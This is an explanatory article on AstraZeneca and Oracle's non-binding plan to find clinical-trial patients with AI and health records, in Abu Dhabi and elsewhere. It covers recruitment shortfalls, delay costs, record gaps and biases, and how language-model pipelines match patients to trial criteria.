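# AstraZeneca and Oracle's plan to find drug-trial patients with AI

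## What the two companies agreed and why trials struggle to find patients

On 20 October 2026 the British-Swedish drug company AstraZeneca and the American software company Oracle announced a non-binding agreement to explore how artificial intelligence (AI) and routine health records could help doctors find patients for clinical trials, which test medicines on people. The first proposed programme, on uncontrolled hypertension (blood pressure that stays above target despite treatment), would run in Abu Dhabi with M42, a health company based there. Many trials take longer than planned because too few suitable patients join, and some close without enough patients to answer the research question. The companies hope that software using hospital records can alert doctors to more suitable patients, and sooner.

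### What the companies announced

According to Oracle's press release, AstraZeneca will contribute its knowledge of diseases and medicines, while Oracle will provide health data, cloud computing, AI, analytics and "clinical workflow" software, which doctors and nurses use to order tests and write notes. Oracle became a large supplier of hospital record systems when it bought Cerner in 2022. It also offers drug companies a research collection of de-identified records, which leave out names and other identifying details. In January it launched an AI platform built around millions of these records (Oracle, 2026). Stan (2026), in *AstraZeneca and Oracle team up on AI to find patients*, listed hospital data of this kind among Oracle's contributions and added regulatory experience to AstraZeneca's.

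According to the release, the work "could include" cancer; cardiovascular, renal and metabolic diseases; respiratory and immunological diseases; and rare diseases. These are AstraZeneca's main lines of business, so the list narrows the plan very little. Recruitment is only one of the proposed uses. The companies also want to explore what they call a continuous learning model, in which findings from trials and ordinary care inform later study design, drug safety monitoring and patient treatment.

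Oracle wrote that the two companies plan to establish shared governance, reusable technical components and agreed outcome measures. Governance presumably means deciding which projects go ahead and who may use which data. Seema Verma, who runs Oracle's health and life sciences business, said that the health systems delivering care would govern the work. The companies have yet to explain how a hospital's authority over its records would fit with a joint committee of the two companies. A reusable component might be a connection to a hospital's record system, or a coded version of a common trial requirement, that engineers build once and reuse in later projects.

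The outcome measures matter most for judging the plan later, because the companies intend to use them to decide whether an approach should spread to other diseases and countries. They have not named any. Their choice could determine in advance whether the plan appears to work. If they count the patients the software flags, the companies can report success even if no more people enter trials. The plan could fail if they instead compare the number of patients enrolled per month with enrolment at similar hospitals that don't use the software.

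### Who said "explore" and who said "will"

Oracle's text is cautious almost throughout. The companies "plan to explore selected use cases", the disease areas "could include" those above, and Mike Sicilia, Oracle's chief executive, spoke of "an opportunity to help". The press was often firmer. Stan opened by saying that the companies "will use AI" and real patient data to find people for trials faster, though the next paragraph explained that the terms were not final. Phil Taylor's pharmaphorum article *AZ and Oracle team up on AI platform for clinical trials* (2026) began by reporting that AstraZeneca "has launched a project". Calatayud's *Astrazeneca arbeitet mit Oracle an Optimierung klinischer Forschung mit KI* (2026), written for the news agency Dow Jones, told German readers that AstraZeneca would work with Oracle from now on to optimise clinical research, and gave no condition in its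 headline or first sentence. EconoTimes' *AstraZeneca and Oracle Plan AI Trial Recruitment Program in Abu Dhabi* (2026) kept to "would" and "proposed", which fits the agreement better.

Some of the confidence in the news coverage came from Oracle itself. Verma said that Oracle "will deliver" the data, cloud, AI and workflow capabilities, and Oracle put "Partner" in its headline but did not mention "non-binding" until the second paragraph.

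Oracle's release also doesn't mention the hypertension programme, M42 or blood pressure, and it names Abu Dhabi only in the dateline, next to Austin. Those details come from AstraZeneca and M42. M42 announced that it had signed a cooperation agreement with both companies, according to the Arabic report *توظيف الذكاء الاصطناعي لتحديد مرضى ضغط الدم غير المنضبط بأبوظبي* (2026) by مركز الاتحاد للأخبار, the news service of the newspaper Al-Ittihad. The stated purpose there, too, is to "explore" ways of using AI-supported health infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, M42 said that qualified professionals would review possible matches, and AstraZeneca said that it would not receive information identifying patients.

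Accounts of the timetable also differ. pharmaphorum reported that further projects would start "in the coming months" across the United States, Europe and the Middle East. Stan named the same regions but gave no date for the planned projects. EconoTimes wrote that the companies had announced no timetable for the governance, the components or the outcome measures. pharmaphorum and EconoTimes can both be right, though it would be odd to start new projects within months with no date for agreeing how to judge them. Oracle's release gives no dates for any of this.

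### What a non-binding term sheet commits the parties to

The document behind the announcement is a term sheet, as Stan reported. This is a short list of the main points that two parties expect to put into a later contract, such as who does what, who pays and who owns the results. Lawyers use it to find disagreements before anyone drafts the full text. If it is non-binding, neither party has to sign the contract or carry out the work, and neither can normally sue the other for walking away. Parties often agree that a few clauses, such as confidentiality, will bind them anyway. AstraZeneca and Oracle have not published their term sheet, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has any such clauses.

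Labelling terms "non-binding" does not always remove every duty. In 2006 two American drug companies, SIGA Technologies and PharmAthene, drew up terms for a licence to a smallpox medicine and marked the sheet "Non Binding Terms". In separate, binding contracts, they promised to negotiate a licence in good faith along those lines if a planned merger fell through. It did, and SIGA then demanded far better terms for itself. The Supreme Court of Delaware held in 2013 that PharmAthene could claim the profits it would have expected from the licence, if the two would have reached a deal but for SIGA's bad faith. SIGA was bound by its promise to negotiate, and without such a promise a term sheet of this kind is close to a public statement of intent.

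So AstraZeneca and Oracle still need to agree the important contracts for their plan. They would need one with each other covering money, ownership and liability. The hospitals that hold the records would have to agree to their use, and each trial needs its own approval from an ethics committee. AstraZeneca said it would assess projects one by one and require the applicable approvals and protections before work begins, EconoTimes reported. Neither company has disclosed a sum.

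### How a trial finds its patients

A trial's sponsor is the organisation that pays for it and is responsible for it, in this case AstraZeneca. Sponsors rarely treat patients themselves. They contract with hospitals and clinics, called trial sites, whose doctors enrol patients and give the treatment. A large trial may use hundreds of sites in dozens of countries, and the sponsor pays each site for the patients it treats.

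Every trial has a written plan, called the protocol, that lists the conditions a person must meet to join (inclusion criteria) and the conditions that rule a person out (exclusion criteria). A trial of a new drug for uncontrolled hypertension might ask for adults whose upper blood pressure reading is at least 140 even though they take two or more medicines. It might exclude anyone who is pregnant, has badly damaged kidneys or has had a stroke in the past six months. Some of these eligibility criteria protect patients from a drug that could harm them. Others keep the patients similar, which makes the drug's effect easier to see.

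Each added criterion shrinks the pool of eligible patients, and the losses multiply. If a trial has ten independent criteria and 80% of people with the disease meet each one, about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power) meet all ten. With twenty such criteria, about 1% do. The true share is usually higher because real criteria overlap. For example, a patient with failing kidneys is also more likely to have had a stroke. Even so, a doctor with a thousand hypertensive patients may have only a few dozen who qualify.

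Finding those few dozen is called prescreening. Staff check existing records for people who may be eligible before anyone asks them to take part. The main source is the electronic health record, the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, medicines, test results and clinical notes. At many sites, a research nurse or coordinator still does this by hand, going through clinic lists and opening files one by one. If a person looks suitable, a clinician checks the match, someone explains the trial, and the person decides whether to consent. Those who consent then have screening tests, because a record can be old or wrong. Only those who pass are enrolled in the trial.

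Sponsors can also use real-world data, which are health data that hospitals, insurers or pharmacies collect in ordinary care rather than for a trial. A sponsor can search a large de-identified collection of these data to estimate how many people would meet a draft set of criteria and which regions they live in. The search produces only counts, so somebody at the hospital has to go back to the identified record to invite a patient. The sponsor and the clinician therefore use the data for separate tasks, even when they use the same software.

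Trials lose potential patients at every step of recruitment. Some attend a hospital that is not a trial site, so nobody considers them. Others have a doctor who has never heard of the trial or has no time to raise it in a short appointment. Many people decline because of the travel, the extra visits or the chance of receiving a placebo. Planners also tend to overestimate how many suitable patients they will find. Researchers joke about this as Lasagna's law, named after the American clinical pharmacologist Louis Lasagna, which holds that the supply of suitable patients drops sharply on the day a trial opens and recovers when it closes. Better prescreening helps find eligible patients who would otherwise go unnoticed, but it does not change people's reasons for declining.

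### How often recruitment fails

When recruitment fails, a sponsor may stop the trial early, let it finish with too few patients, or reach the target late. Published figures vary a good deal depending on which of these outcomes the researchers counted.

In *Unsuccessful trial accrual and human subjects protections* (2015), Benjamin Carlisle and colleagues examined 2,579 trials that closed in 2011 and were listed on the American public register. They found that 481 of them, or 19%, had either stopped because of poor recruitment or finished with less than 85% of the patients they had planned for. About 48,000 people had joined those 481 trials. A trial that falls so far short often cannot distinguish a real effect of the drug from chance, so many of these volunteers took on risk and inconvenience without the trial producing a clear result. The rate was 16% for industry-funded trials, which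 is the better guide for a sponsor like AstraZeneca, and 25% for trials with other funders. Trials with more eligibility criteria fell short more often.

Publicly funded trials in Britain did worse on a stricter test. In *Recruitment and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials* (2017), Stephen Walters and colleagues reviewed 151 trials paid for by a national research programme. Only 56% reached their final recruitment target, but 79% reached at least four-fifths of it, so most of the trials that missed fell short by a fifth or less. With public budgets, trial leaders also could not easily add many more hospitals when recruitment lagged.

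Drug companies can do that, so for large ones delay is more common than outright failure. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a research group at Tufts University in Boston, studied about 150 industry trials and reported in 2013 that 89% eventually met their enrolment goals, often after nearly doubling the planned time. Among individual sites, 11% enrolled nobody and another 37% missed their targets. Sponsors pay to set up and train each site even if it enrols no patients.

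Articles and sales brochures about recruitment often claim that 80% of trials enrol late. The origin of the figure is unclear, and it circulates in several versions, including that 80% of trials miss their enrolment timelines, that 80% run at least a month behind, and that 86% fail to recruit on time. Writers seldom give a sample, a period or a definition of lateness for any of these, and their references tend to lead to another article or a consultancy's report rather than a dataset. The Tufts findings make it plausible that most industry trials overrun, but they do not establish the 80% figure, which is too poorly sourced to serve as a baseline for measuring what AstraZeneca and Oracle achieve.

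### What a day of delay costs

The Tufts Center also produced the best-known estimates of what delays cost. *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development* (2024), by Zachary Smith, Joseph DiMasi and Kenneth Getz, estimates that one day of delay loses about $500,000 in sales on average. It puts the direct cost of running a trial at about $40,000 a day in phases II and III, when researchers look for an effect in patients and then try to confirm it in larger groups. Trade articles had long repeated older figures of up to $8 million a day.

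Delays reduce sales because a drug's patent expires on a fixed date, however long the trials take. Each day of delay therefore means one less day of patent-protected sales. On these averages, a trial that overruns by 90 days costs its sponsor $3.6 million in running expenses and $45 million in lost sales.

However, only the running expenses are certain. Many drugs fail in trials, and a drug that never reaches the market has no sales to lose. If the drug in this example had a 50% chance of approval, the expected loss of sales would be halved to $22.5 million. Lost profit would also be smaller than lost sales, and a few very successful medicines pull the average up. Even so, the estimated losses are large enough that a drug company would pay for software that shortened recruitment by a few weeks. Faster recruitment also benefits patients in ways that are harder to put in money, because they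 get effective drugs sooner and trial participants learn earlier if a drug does not work.

### Similar agreements and later news

AstraZeneca already had a partner for finding patients. On 2 December 2025, Pangaea Data (2025) announced a multi-year collaboration with the company to improve how doctors identify, diagnose and treat patients and connect them to existing therapies and clinical trials. This work overlaps heavily with the Oracle plan. Pangaea's software combines clinical records with scans, genetic data and pathology results, and Pangaea said Microsoft and Nvidia supply the underlying technology.

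Two descriptions of that deal differ on what AstraZeneca is paying for. Pangaea Data announced that the partners would "co-develop" a platform, which would mean part of it has yet to be built. According to KMWorld's *Pangaea Data partners with AstraZeneca to advance precision healthcare*, AstraZeneca will sponsor the configuration, validation and deployment of a platform that Pangaea already sells, which would need fitting to each hospital. Either way, the commitment is more specific than anything AstraZeneca and Oracle have announced, because it concerns an identifiable piece of software.

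Oracle has announced several health partnerships on non-binding terms. In May 2025 it announced one with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and predicted that the partnership would become a standard for collaboration between public and private bodies. In November 2025 it announced another with the Cancer Center Informatics Society (Ci4CC), whose members work on data systems at American cancer centres. The society hoped to combine Oracle's AI with real-world data from its national network of centres to "incubate and operationalize" research projects. The non-binding terms appeared near the end of the release, after the quotations. Oracle often opens partnerships with releases like these, so they are weak evidence that a working system will follow.

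In the same month, Oracle (2025) and M42 also announced that they were working on unified patient records that would be accessible across the United Arab Emirates and include genetic data from a national programme. If that project succeeds, a search for hypertensive patients in Abu Dhabi could draw on a patient's history from many clinics, rather than the partial history held by a single hospital.

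By early December 2026, neither AstraZeneca nor Oracle had announced a binding contract, the start of the hypertension programme or any results from it. AstraZeneca made other commitments in the same city within days of the Oracle agreement. On 21 October, Al-Ittihad's news service (مركز الاتحاد للأخبار, 2026) reported in *بحضور ذياب بن محمد بن زايد.. "صحة أبوظبي" تبرم اتفاقيات تعاون* that Abu Dhabi's Department of Health had signed agreements with parties including AstraZeneca and Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, an M42 hospital. Three days later, Al Nowais (2026) reported in *AstraZeneca and Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi team up* that the company and the hospital planned $50 million of clinical trials in cardiovascular, renal and metabolic diseases, with the first studies to start before the end of the year. Unlike the Oracle agreement, that plan has a budget and a start date, but it has no announced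 role for Oracle.

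## The health records and whom they leave out

Oracle Health Real-World Data, Oracle's collection of de-identified records for research, would suit the projects that the companies hope to run in the United States, but they have not said whether they will use it. Oracle (2025) describes it as a "national (US) clinical data set", so it would not help find patients in Abu Dhabi. A programme there needs local records, which the emirate's hospitals share through an exchange run by an M42 company.

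### Oracle's American records

The collection began at Cerner, which became Oracle Health after Oracle took it over in 2022, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle ramps up agentic AI for healthcare, unveils new features for patients*. Cerner had pooled de-identified records from its customers for years, first in a database named Health Facts and later in Cerner Real-World Data. *Standardized Health data and Research Exchange (SHaRE)* (Davis, Ehwerhemuepha and colleagues, 2022) describes a group of American health organisations that supplied records to both databases.

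Hospitals now contribute by joining Oracle's Learning Health Network. According to Oracle's *Learning Health Network*, members can use the pooled data for their own research, hear about studies that need hospitals, and earn money from trials funded by drug companies. They can still use their own data elsewhere. In the user guide to its data platform, Oracle (2025) writes that identifying details are removed from the records before Oracle receives them. But the guide's introduction puts de-identification last, after the platform has gathered and standardised the data. The difference matters to a hospital thinking of joining because it determines whether Oracle handles patients' names for this purpose.

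Oracle said in January 2026 that the collection held more than 129 million records as of November 2025. In early 2024 it held 108 million, from 117 health systems, according to Oracle's *The Impact of Real-World Data and Cloud Technology on Clinical Research*. By the end of May 2024, the network had 143 member systems with 3,692 hospitals and other facilities.

There are fewer people than records because Oracle removes duplicates within a health system but not between systems, so a person who attends two may be counted twice. If one person in four appeared twice, 129 million records would represent about 103 million people. A trial can recruit only those who still attend, and many have moved away, died or stopped attending. *Oracle Real-World Data*, by Issa, Raad and colleagues, covers 26.3 million people whose hospital records Oracle had linked to insurance claims. Only 11.1 million of them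 (42%) had seen a health provider in the latest year.

According to Oracle, a record can contain demographic details, visits, diagnoses, allergies, vaccinations, laboratory results, medicines, procedures, questionnaires, and measurements such as weight and blood pressure. Hospitals use different local codes for the same thing, so Oracle translates them into shared ones. It also offers the data in OMOP, a public format that lets researchers run the same query on many databases.

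To count Americans with uncontrolled hypertension, an analyst could search for everyone with a hypertension code in the diagnosis table, at least two blood pressure drugs in the medicines table, and a latest upper reading of 140 or more in the measurements table. The listed tables don't include doctors' free-text notes, so this kind of query will miss anything recorded only there, such as a patient stopping a drug because of dizziness.

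Customers reach the collection through the Oracle Life Sciences AI Data Platform, a set of cloud tools. Each customer gets a private area, where its analysts write queries, run statistical programs, draw charts and, if they have permission, add the company's own data. Oracle recommends the platform for feasibility checks, in which a researcher estimates whether enough suitable patients exist before committing to a study. Oracle's *Data intelligence* also lists identifying promising hospitals and assessing inclusion and exclusion criteria as uses. Since January the platform has also had AI agents that take a question in ordinary language, ask the user to clarify it and propose an analysis for approval.

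The data are better suited to counting patients than to tracking them. Oracle publishes the collection in dated releases. Its October 2025 guide lists releases from November 2024 and May 2025, so the newest was about five months old at the time. Oracle also shifts the dates in the records by whole weeks and keeps no location more precise than the state. An analyst can still measure the time between a patient's stroke and a later blood pressure reading, but cannot tell which patients have upcoming appointments.

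### How records without names can lead to a patient

A search of de-identified records gives the sponsor only a count of matching patients, so recruitment networks run a second search. The hospitals that join the trial apply the same criteria to their own records, which include names, and their staff contact the patients who match.

Suppose the pool contains 4,000 likely candidates for a hypertension trial, 300 of them at one hospital group. The sponsor can see that the group is worth approaching and how the total would change if it relaxed a criterion. Once the group joins, it searches its live records and might find 340 people instead of 300, because some patients' blood pressure has changed since the pool's last release. The sponsor needs only patient counts until this point, when a research nurse can open each of the 340 files.

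Oracle anonymises the contributing sites and removes the identifiers of doctors and other providers, so a customer who counts eligible patients in the collection should not be able to tell which hospitals treat them. Oracle or the hospitals must supply that information. Oracle sells a service for this called Site Feasibility, which it described in October 2024. It helps sponsors choose trial sites by showing where participating facilities have eligible or partly eligible patients. A separate product, the Patient Recruitment Cloud Service, works at sites that have already joined a trial and shows authorised study teams which patients in their own health system might qualify.

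Seema Verma of Oracle would like doctors and patients to receive notices of relevant trials inside the health record or the patient portal, the website where people see their own results (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI's next act*). Some hospitals already do something similar with other suppliers. AJMC (2026) reported that Ochsner Health, an American hospital group that works with the company Paradigm Health, checks patients who are due to visit in the next week or two and alerts the care team when one meets all of a trial's criteria. This screening requires names, appointments and recent test results, which only the live record has.

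The companies have confirmed only parts of this for their own plan. AstraZeneca said the work would use de-identified real-world data, and M42 said researchers would contact people only under approved study rules, as EconoTimes reported. These statements fit a two-stage search, but Oracle did not describe one in its October release. It also did not name a dataset, mention Site Feasibility or the Patient Recruitment Cloud Service, or explain where the search for individuals would run.

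The idea that the search would run inside the health system is therefore an inference from Oracle's existing products and the way other networks operate. The inference is fairly safe, because AstraZeneca has ruled out receiving patients' identities and somebody has to know whom to invite. It is much less certain whether Oracle's American collection has any part in the plan, and whether Oracle's staff could see identified records while running software for a hospital.

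### The records in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi has had a health information exchange, called Malaffi ("my file" in Arabic), since 2019. It gathers information from the separate record systems of hospitals and clinics, so a doctor at one can see a patient's records from another. Abu Dhabi Health Data Services, an M42 company, operates Malaffi and has said that it connects every hospital in the emirate, along with clinics that together account for nearly all patient visits.

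If the hypertension programme can use Malaffi, it will have a clear advantage over a search in most American hospitals, because a prescription from a private clinic and a blood pressure reading from a public hospital would appear in the same file. Oracle's collection is larger, but it may hold two unlinked, partial records for the same American patient.

Malaffi still lacks records of care that patients received abroad. Most people in Abu Dhabi are foreign nationals, and many arrived as adults. An engineer who moved from India last year may have been treated for high blood pressure for ten years but have only one local reading. The local record would not show the six months of stable treatment that a trial might require. Dubai also has its own exchange, Nabidh, so a doctor in Abu Dhabi can see only the records of Dubai care that the two systems share.

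The unified national record that Oracle and M42 announced in November 2025 is meant to reach further, and Oracle wrote that patients would be able to access it through a portal. Its genetic results would come from the Emirati Genome Program, and doctors could use them to check whether a patient's genes make a drug less likely to work before prescribing it. The genetic data would help little with a general search for trial patients, because the programme was set up for Emirati citizens, who are a minority of the country's residents.

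Oracle gave no completion date and did not explain how the new record would connect to Malaffi, which appears only in the description of M42 at the end of the announcement. pharmaphorum mentioned the new record in its report on the AstraZeneca agreement but did not say that the hypertension programme would use it. The choice of records matters because one hospital's files, Malaffi and a finished national record would provide very different amounts of information, and an exchange that exists for treatment may need separate permission before anyone searches it for research.

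### How gaps produce missed patients and false matches

Much of the trouble comes from care that a patient received elsewhere, because a hospital's search covers only its own files. Its doctors can often look up one patient's history from other hospitals, but a program usually cannot search those histories for thousands of people at once.

The search might miss a woman who takes two drugs for high blood pressure, one prescribed by her family doctor and the other by a cardiologist in another health system. Suppose the family doctor's group joins a trial for people whose blood pressure remains high on at least two drugs. The woman qualifies, but the search leaves her out because the group's record lists only one of her drugs. Nobody is likely to notice the mistake, because staff review only the patients the search finds.

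Old measurements more often cause false matches. Suppose a man has a reading of 158 at a hospital in March. In April, a clinic that doesn't share records with the hospital adds a drug, and by summer his reading is 126. The latest reading in the hospital's file is still 158, so a search in September flags him as uncontrolled. A nurse reads his notes and calls him, and he may even come in for a screening visit before anyone finds out. This wastes staff time and perhaps a trip, but the hospital does learn of the error. Hospitals that judge their software only by the patients it flags will tend to overrate it, because they don't count the patients it missed.

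A full record from every provider would prevent both of these mistakes, but it would help less with facts that doctors write only in free text. A trial might exclude people who have fainted on a blood pressure drug, for example, and a doctor may find it quicker to type a sentence about a faint than to fill in a form. A search of the structured fields would then miss the faint and flag a patient whom the trial has to turn away. Software that reads notes can recover some of this information if it has access to them.

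Billing also distorts records. Oracle warns that staff typically enter diagnoses during a visit for billing purposes. A doctor who orders a heart scan may enter "heart failure" as the reason, and the code can stay in the file after the scan comes back normal. A trial that excludes people with heart failure then loses a suitable candidate. Real conditions also go unrecorded, because a surgeon who sets a broken wrist has little reason to add a code for high blood pressure.

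This second problem matters for hypertension, because a patient can have several high readings on file without anyone entering the diagnosis. A program that starts with diagnosis codes would miss these patients. One that starts with the readings could find many of them, but it would also flag more people whose reading was high only because they were in pain or nervous that day, so its designers would have to decide how many high readings to require. Neither approach can find people who have never had their blood pressure measured.

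### Who is under-represented

Issa and colleagues, all Oracle employees, compared the patients in the linked records and claims with US census estimates. They counted only people who had seen a provider between May 2024 and April 2025.

| Group | Share of Oracle's linked data | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| Asian | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| Two or more races | 9.5% | 3.1% |
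| Women | 54.9% | 50.6% |
| Living in the South | 31.1% | 39.0% |
| Living in the West | 29.7% | 23.5% |

The records include about half as many Asian patients as expected, and about a fifth fewer Black patients and Southerners. Among patients whose ethnicity is recorded, roughly 26% are Hispanic, compared with an expected 19.5%. The ages match fairly well. Some of the racial gap may come from record-keeping, because the "two or more races" group is three times its expected size and probably includes people whom the census would count as Black or Asian. Record-keeping doesn't explain the shortage of Southerners, which matters particularly for a hypertension trial because high blood pressure is more common in the South than in the rest of the country.

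Issa and colleagues concluded that the data offer "optimal demographic representativeness", which is too generous for a dataset with half the expected share of Asian patients. They studied only people with insurance claims, so they could also have missed that the uninsured, who see doctors less often and have less detailed records, are underrepresented. The full collection of 129 million may be more or less representative than this subset.

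Sick people also leave more data than healthy ones, because every visit, test and prescription adds to the file. A search that requires complete records will therefore favour the very ill, but many trials exclude people with several serious diseases. A fairly healthy person with high blood pressure who sees a doctor once a year could be an ideal candidate and still have too little on file to match.

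It is less clear whether searching records changes who ends up in a trial. Searching could bring in a wider range of patients, because a program checks everyone on file, while a busy doctor tends to think of those who visit often and ask questions. It could also leave some groups underrepresented, because a group with few or incomplete records will produce few matches.

After the search, trial staff also make choices that can affect who takes part more than the search itself does. Researchers studying body weight at five American health systems found just over 5 million eligible patients in the records. They invited 40,048 of them, or 0.8%, and enrolled 1,085. With so few invitations, who took part depended heavily on whom the sites approached and how. For example, invitations through a patient portal reach only people who have an account and check it, and a nurse in a waiting room meets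 only those who turn up. To learn whether their software helps, AstraZeneca and Oracle would need to compare the patients it flags, those whom staff invite and those who enrol, by age, sex and ethnic group. Figures for enrolled patients alone would not show at which stage a group dropped out.

### Other record networks

Oracle has several competitors, and at least one has a collection of about the same size. Epic, the biggest supplier of hospital record software in the United States, pools its customers' de-identified data in a collection called Cosmos. Epic merges the records of patients treated by more than one of its customers, so the same patient is less likely to appear twice in Cosmos than in Oracle's collection. Truveta, founded by American health systems, has over 130 million records and updates them daily, according to *Continuously updated real world clinical data*. TriNetX works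 in many countries and with hospitals that use different record software.

| Network | Where the patients are | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle Health Real-World Data | United States | Over 129 million records (November 2025); a person may count more than once; dated releases |
| Epic Cosmos | Mostly United States | Merges a person's records across health systems |
| Truveta | United States | Over 130 million records; daily updates |
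| TriNetX | Many countries | Sponsors query counts; hospitals can look up their own patients |

Oracle's and Truveta's totals are not directly comparable, because the companies may count at different dates and treat duplicates differently. A bigger pool is also not always more useful to a sponsor. Epic reserves direct use of Cosmos mainly for the organisations that contribute to it, whereas TriNetX built its business on letting drug companies count patients and then contact those patients' hospitals. TriNetX is therefore the closest existing model for what AstraZeneca seems to want from Oracle.

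Oracle has an advantage because it also supplies the software that doctors use during appointments, so it could show them an alert about a trial while the patient is in the room. That works only in hospitals that use Oracle's system, and many of the large university hospitals that run the most trials use Epic. For its American projects, AstraZeneca would have to work with other suppliers as well or accept that its search will miss those hospitals.

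## How software decides whether a patient fits a trial

Beyond Oracle's mention of "modern applications and AI", AstraZeneca and Oracle have not said how their software would match patients to trials. They also have not named the trials they would recruit for in Abu Dhabi. Most published systems share similar steps. They break a trial's criteria into single conditions, look for evidence on each one in a patient's record, and give staff a ranked list to check. Recent systems mostly use a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can read clinical notes and trial criteria and answer questions about them.

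### The criteria of a real trial

One example is BaxHTN, a completed AstraZeneca trial with public criteria. It tested the drug baxdrostat, which reduces the body's output of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt. Screening ended in February 2025, so nobody will search Abu Dhabi's records for BaxHTN patients, but another trial in uncontrolled hypertension might have similar criteria.

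*Baxdrostat for uncontrolled and resistant hypertension* (Flack, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for entering the trial. Participants had to be at least 18 and have a systolic pressure (the upper of the two readings), measured sitting down, from 140 to below 170 mmHg. The trial counted people on two blood pressure drugs as having uncontrolled hypertension and people on three or more as having resistant hypertension. The drugs had to come from different classes and include a diuretic, which makes the kidneys pass more salt and water. Patients had to have taken them unchanged for at least four weeks, at the highest dose they could tolerate. Blood tests had to show adequate kidney function and a potassium level from 3.5 to below 5.0.

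The longer list of exclusions ruled out people who had had a stroke or heart attack in the past six months, and people with low sodium, poorly controlled diabetes, a very slow or very fast pulse, or high blood pressure caused by certain other diseases. It also ruled out anyone who had taken particular drugs in the past four weeks, including spironolactone, which blocks the action of aldosterone.

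### From written criteria to a ranked list

The software starts by splitting the criteria into single conditions that are each true or false for a given patient. BaxHTN's rule on medicines contains at least five: the patient takes two or more blood pressure drugs, the drugs belong to different classes, one is a diuretic, the doses are as high as the patient can tolerate, and the treatment has not changed for four weeks. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system called VERDICT, which stores each condition with its type, its possible values and a link to its source sentence. Its developers found that this step handled 94.3% of criteria fully correctly, so splitting now causes relatively few mistakes.

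Next, the software turns the trial's entry conditions that hospitals store as codes or numbers into a database query. For BaxHTN, it could start with the search of Oracle's records described earlier, which covers blood pressure and medicines, and add an upper blood pressure limit and the kidney and potassium results. The query can search all of a hospital's patients quickly and cheaply, and it gives the same answer each time if the data have not changed.

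Writing the query correctly is harder. In *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to translate criteria into queries for OMOP, the public data format that Oracle also offers. The model found the right code for 48.5% of 357 medical terms. It did best on drugs (73%) and worst on measurements (38%), which matter most for blood pressure. An older tool that compares spellings got 32% right overall. The researchers then tried eight language models on 19 trials, and about a third of the attempts produced invalid codes, such as codes from the wrong category or leftover placeholders. All eight models are now old, and current ones probably do better. A person still needs to check the codes, because a query with a wrong code can run normally and return a plausible list of the wrong patients.

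Codes and numbers cover only some of the criteria. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling*, searched the records of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, for the criteria of five dementia trials. They could always find a patient's age and sex. They found information on excluded diagnoses for 67% to 100% of patients, depending on the trial, but they could not search for cognitive test scores or gene tests for any trial. A hypertension trial relies more on routine measurements, so more of its criteria could probably be found in patient records, but these may have no field for the highest dose a patient can tolerate.

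For conditions like that, the software has to search the notes. A patient's notes can run to many thousands of words, so a retrieval program first divides them into passages and picks the ones closest in wording or meaning to the condition. For the dose condition, it might pick a doctor's remark that the patient's ankles swelled on 10 mg. Retrieval saves money because the language model reads a few passages instead of the whole file. But *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025) warns that it can lose the order of events. A passage saying blood pressure is "now well controlled" is misleading if it dates from 2021 and the model isn't given the date.

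The language model then receives the condition and the passages and answers "met", "not met" or "unknown". Better systems also make it cite the sentence it relied on, so a nurse can check the answer without reading the whole file. The table shows how this might work for an invented patient and some of BaxHTN's conditions.

| Condition | What her record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 or over | Date of birth; she is 58 | Met |
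| Seated systolic pressure from 140 to below 170 | One reading of 152, eight weeks ago | Met, on one reading |
| Two or more blood pressure drugs of different classes | Amlodipine, indapamide and propranolol | Met |
| A diuretic among them | Indapamide | Met |
| Unchanged for four weeks | Same prescriptions since March | Met |
| Highest dose she can tolerate | Note: ankles swelled on more amlodipine; indapamide at full dose | Met |
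| Potassium from 3.5 to below 5.0 | No result on file | Unknown |
| No stroke in the past six months | Letter mentions a stroke in 2019 | Met |

A simple search for the word "stroke" would have excluded this woman, although hers happened years ago. Her propranolol is also ambiguous, because doctors prescribe this beta blocker both for high blood pressure and to prevent migraine. BaxHTN did not count beta blockers taken for another condition. If her notes mention migraine, she counts as taking two drugs and has uncontrolled hypertension by the trial's definition, but a query that only counts drugs would find three and class her as resistant.

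The software now has to combine the verdicts. If it flags only people who meet every condition, it will drop this woman because nobody has tested her potassium, even though that takes only one blood sample. If it treats every unknown as met, it will flag many ineligible people. Morrison and colleagues note that strict matching often excludes patients who could still qualify in practice, and describe one system that did better by weighting the more important criteria more heavily.

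VERDICT handles missing information with rules written in advance. A hospital might decide to assume that a patient has not had a rare disease unless the record mentions it, but to treat a missing blood test result as unknown. The language model only reads the text, and a separate logic program combines the verdicts under the hospital's rules. The program then lists what it assumed and the smallest change that would reverse the result.

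Tests of language models that made the whole decision themselves suggest that this separation is worthwhile. Even when the researchers applied the rules to each missing item for them, the models reached the decision that the rules required in only 71% to 81% of cases. The researchers also edited patients' records to remove the reasons a model had given for rejecting them. The models changed their answers in 27% to 65% of these cases, though the true rates may differ because some of the edits were faulty. If a nurse fixes the stated problem, the software may still reject the patient in its next search.

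Finally, the software ranks the patients so that staff can start with the most promising. The woman in the example should rank fairly high, with a note that she needs a potassium test and a repeat blood pressure reading. Her position matters because a coordinator with a free afternoon may review only a dozen files.

### Why blood pressure records mislead

Blood pressure changes through the day, so a single reading can be misleading. BaxHTN's staff let each patient rest for five minutes and then took three readings about a minute apart, as Flack and colleagues describe. A hospital file may contain one reading taken just after the patient had hurried in. Searching for high readings makes this worse, because it picks out people whose last reading happened to be unusually high for them. Their next reading will on average be lower, even if their treatment stays the same.

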